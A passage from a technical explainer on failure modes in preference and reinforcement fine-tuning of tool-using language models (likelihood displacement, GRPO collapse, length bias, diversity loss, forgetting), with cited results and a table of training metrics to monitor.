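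Of these remedies, the likelihood term has the best evidence from tool use, but that evidence comes from one set of experiments with Python. NVIDIA's DPO experiment on invented tool calls also included supervised and KL terms but doesn't show how much they contributed. The evidence for CHES filtering and for preserving the pair's total probability comes from chat and refusal data.

### Displacement in reinforcement learning

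GRPO can also cause displacement because it lowers the probability of wrong attempts, even though it directly rewards correct attempts and not just the gap between two attempts. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found displacement in Qwen2.5 models that they trained to answer questions with a search engine. All four models they tested, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps of ordinary GRPO.

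In one run, training collapsed in three phases. At first, the reward rose but the likelihood of correct attempts hardly changed. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward collapsed.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of individual GRPO updates on questions with both correct and wrong attempts. They applied one update for each question and restored the model before the next. With the model from steps 120–140, more than half of these updates made the correct attempts less likely.

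They blame two features of search trajectories. First, wrong attempts often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them returned the same documents as a correct attempt's search, but GRPO penalised it along with the wrong answer. Second, search results are unlike the model's own writing, so the model assigns lower probabilities to what it writes after reading them. Improbable wrong attempts produce large gradients, which also lower the probability of similar correct attempts. In one example from late in training, the model wrote a long stretch of nonsense before searching when asked to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*.

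Their remedy, LLDS, penalises falls in token probability, but only in attempts with a non-negative advantage and only within steps whose total probability has fallen. With a weight of 0.01, it delayed one model's collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training remained stable past step 500. These are the average shares of exactly matching answers over seven benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS | PPO |
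|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 0.385 |

The GRPO and PPO scores come from the earlier Search-R1 project, and the GRPO score was taken before the collapse. LLDS may therefore lead partly because it could train for longer. The first model also kept searching only once per question until Deng and colleagues relaxed the penalty on its final answers, which raised its score to 0.440.

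The experiment with different weights is good evidence that preventing displacement prevents collapse. But LLDS also limits how much the model can change, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of preventing displacement from that of restraining updates in general. A comparison with an equally strong KL penalty would help separate them.

These results show that switching from DPO to reinforcement learning isn't enough to avoid displacement. PPO, an older method that uses a second network, is usually more stable in this setting. But it beat ordinary GRPO on only one of the four models, so its stability didn't reliably produce better scores.

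### Length bias

DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a trajectory, so a small change per token has a much larger effect on a long trajectory than on a short one. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives an extreme case, using DPO to discourage repetition in a model that reads and writes single bytes. The rejected response was longer in 99% of the pairs, and median lengths were 634 bytes for preferred responses and 4,918 for rejected ones.

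For a pair with these lengths, making every byte of the preferred response 0.5% more probable adds about 3 to its log-ratio, while making every byte of the rejected response 0.5% less probable subtracts about 25 from its log-ratio. With β = 0.1, these changes add 0.3 and 2.5 to the margin, respectively. Suppressing the long response is therefore a much easier way to lower the loss than promoting the short one. Trajectories with many tool calls could create the same imbalance, even if tool outputs are masked.

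The developers divided each log-ratio by the response's length, which gives the two changes equal weight. This makes the margins much smaller, so this version needs a larger β. But normalising the loss didn't fix the selection of pairs. Their rule for logic problems preferred the correct response with the shortest reasoning, so it systematically selected responses with no reasoning. They changed the rule to require the preferred response to contain at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, and to match the total lengths of the two responses as closely as possible.

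For multi-step tasks, Shi and colleagues' DMPO normalises by the number of steps, and it held up better than DPO when losing attempts were long. How much it normalises depends on γ. With γ = 0.5, the weights in an attempt never add up to more than 2. As γ approaches 1, their sum approaches (*T* + 1)/2 for an attempt with *T* steps, so a 20-step attempt gets almost twice the total weight of a 10-step one. In their shopping task, smaller values of γ worked best with noisy losing attempts and larger values with clean ones. *SDPO* (2025) argues that DMPO's derivation misapplies the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't justify the length normalisation, which weakens the theory but not the experimental results.

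*Every FLOP Counts* warns that length regularisation may weaken training on difficult cases that need long responses. In tool use, these could be the questions that need the most searches.

### Loss of diversity

Useful pairs become scarcer as a model's attempts become more alike. In Pang and colleagues' ARC experiment, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model gave no wrong answers to many questions. Pang and colleagues had raised the sampling temperature for the third round to try to get enough wrong answers, but the number of pairs still fell.

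The number of pairs can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, even if its answers remain varied. Majority voting is a rough check on variety, because it helps only if a model's answers vary. Before training, voting over 32 answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, removing 34% of the errors. After four rounds, it raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%, removing 39%, so the model's answers on this test apparently still varied in useful ways.

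The evidence from tool use is less reassuring. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, diversity fell quickly. Adding the likelihood term, a remedy for displacement, seemed to speed up this loss, as the best model then came from the second round instead of the third. Reduced diversity may also be one reason for Tool-Light's decline after two rounds.

### Forgetting other skills

DPO's loss measures only the training pairs, so the model can lose abilities that the pairs don't exercise. In chat training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues found that preserving the pair's total probability improved general benchmark scores by more than 9% in relative terms and AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20%. This is indirect evidence that unwanted changes outside the pairs had been hurting the model's other skills. *One Byte, One Token* reports that training its model against repetition with DPO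 alone harmed precise reasoning, and that fine-tuning on good samples before DPO restored it.

Research on tool use offers little direct evidence, because most studies test only tasks similar to those in training. Updating the reference policy every round probably increases the risk, and mixing in pairs from other kinds of task might reduce it.

### What to watch during training

Neither the DPO loss nor the average reward reliably reveals these problems. The loss can fall while preferred trajectories become less likely, and in Deng and colleagues' run the reward rose for about 60 steps after the likelihood of correct attempts had started to fall. Response length and the number of valid searches also stayed almost constant. More useful measurements include:

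| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred trajectories, tracked separately | Both fall, along with accuracy | Displacement |
| Lowest token log-ratio in each preferred trajectory | A few extremely low values | Displacement concentrated in a few tokens |
| Log-probability of each step in correct attempts | Good first searches become less likely | Penalties from wrong attempts with similar searches |
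| Entropy and gradient size | A sudden rise in both | Approaching collapse |
| Entropy and share of questions with both right and wrong attempts | A steady fall in both | Loss of diversity |
| Accuracy by trajectory length | Losses concentrated on long tasks | Length bias |
| Scores on unrelated tasks | A fall after each round | Forgetting |

Developers should take these measurements on questions kept out of training, and often enough to catch a problem within a round. Xiong and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 such questions every 50 steps, and the best version usually appeared between steps 150 and 600. Training on very few pairs is also risky. In *One Byte, One Token*, a model trained on 218 pairs ranked 37.5% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, and repeated itself more often than before.
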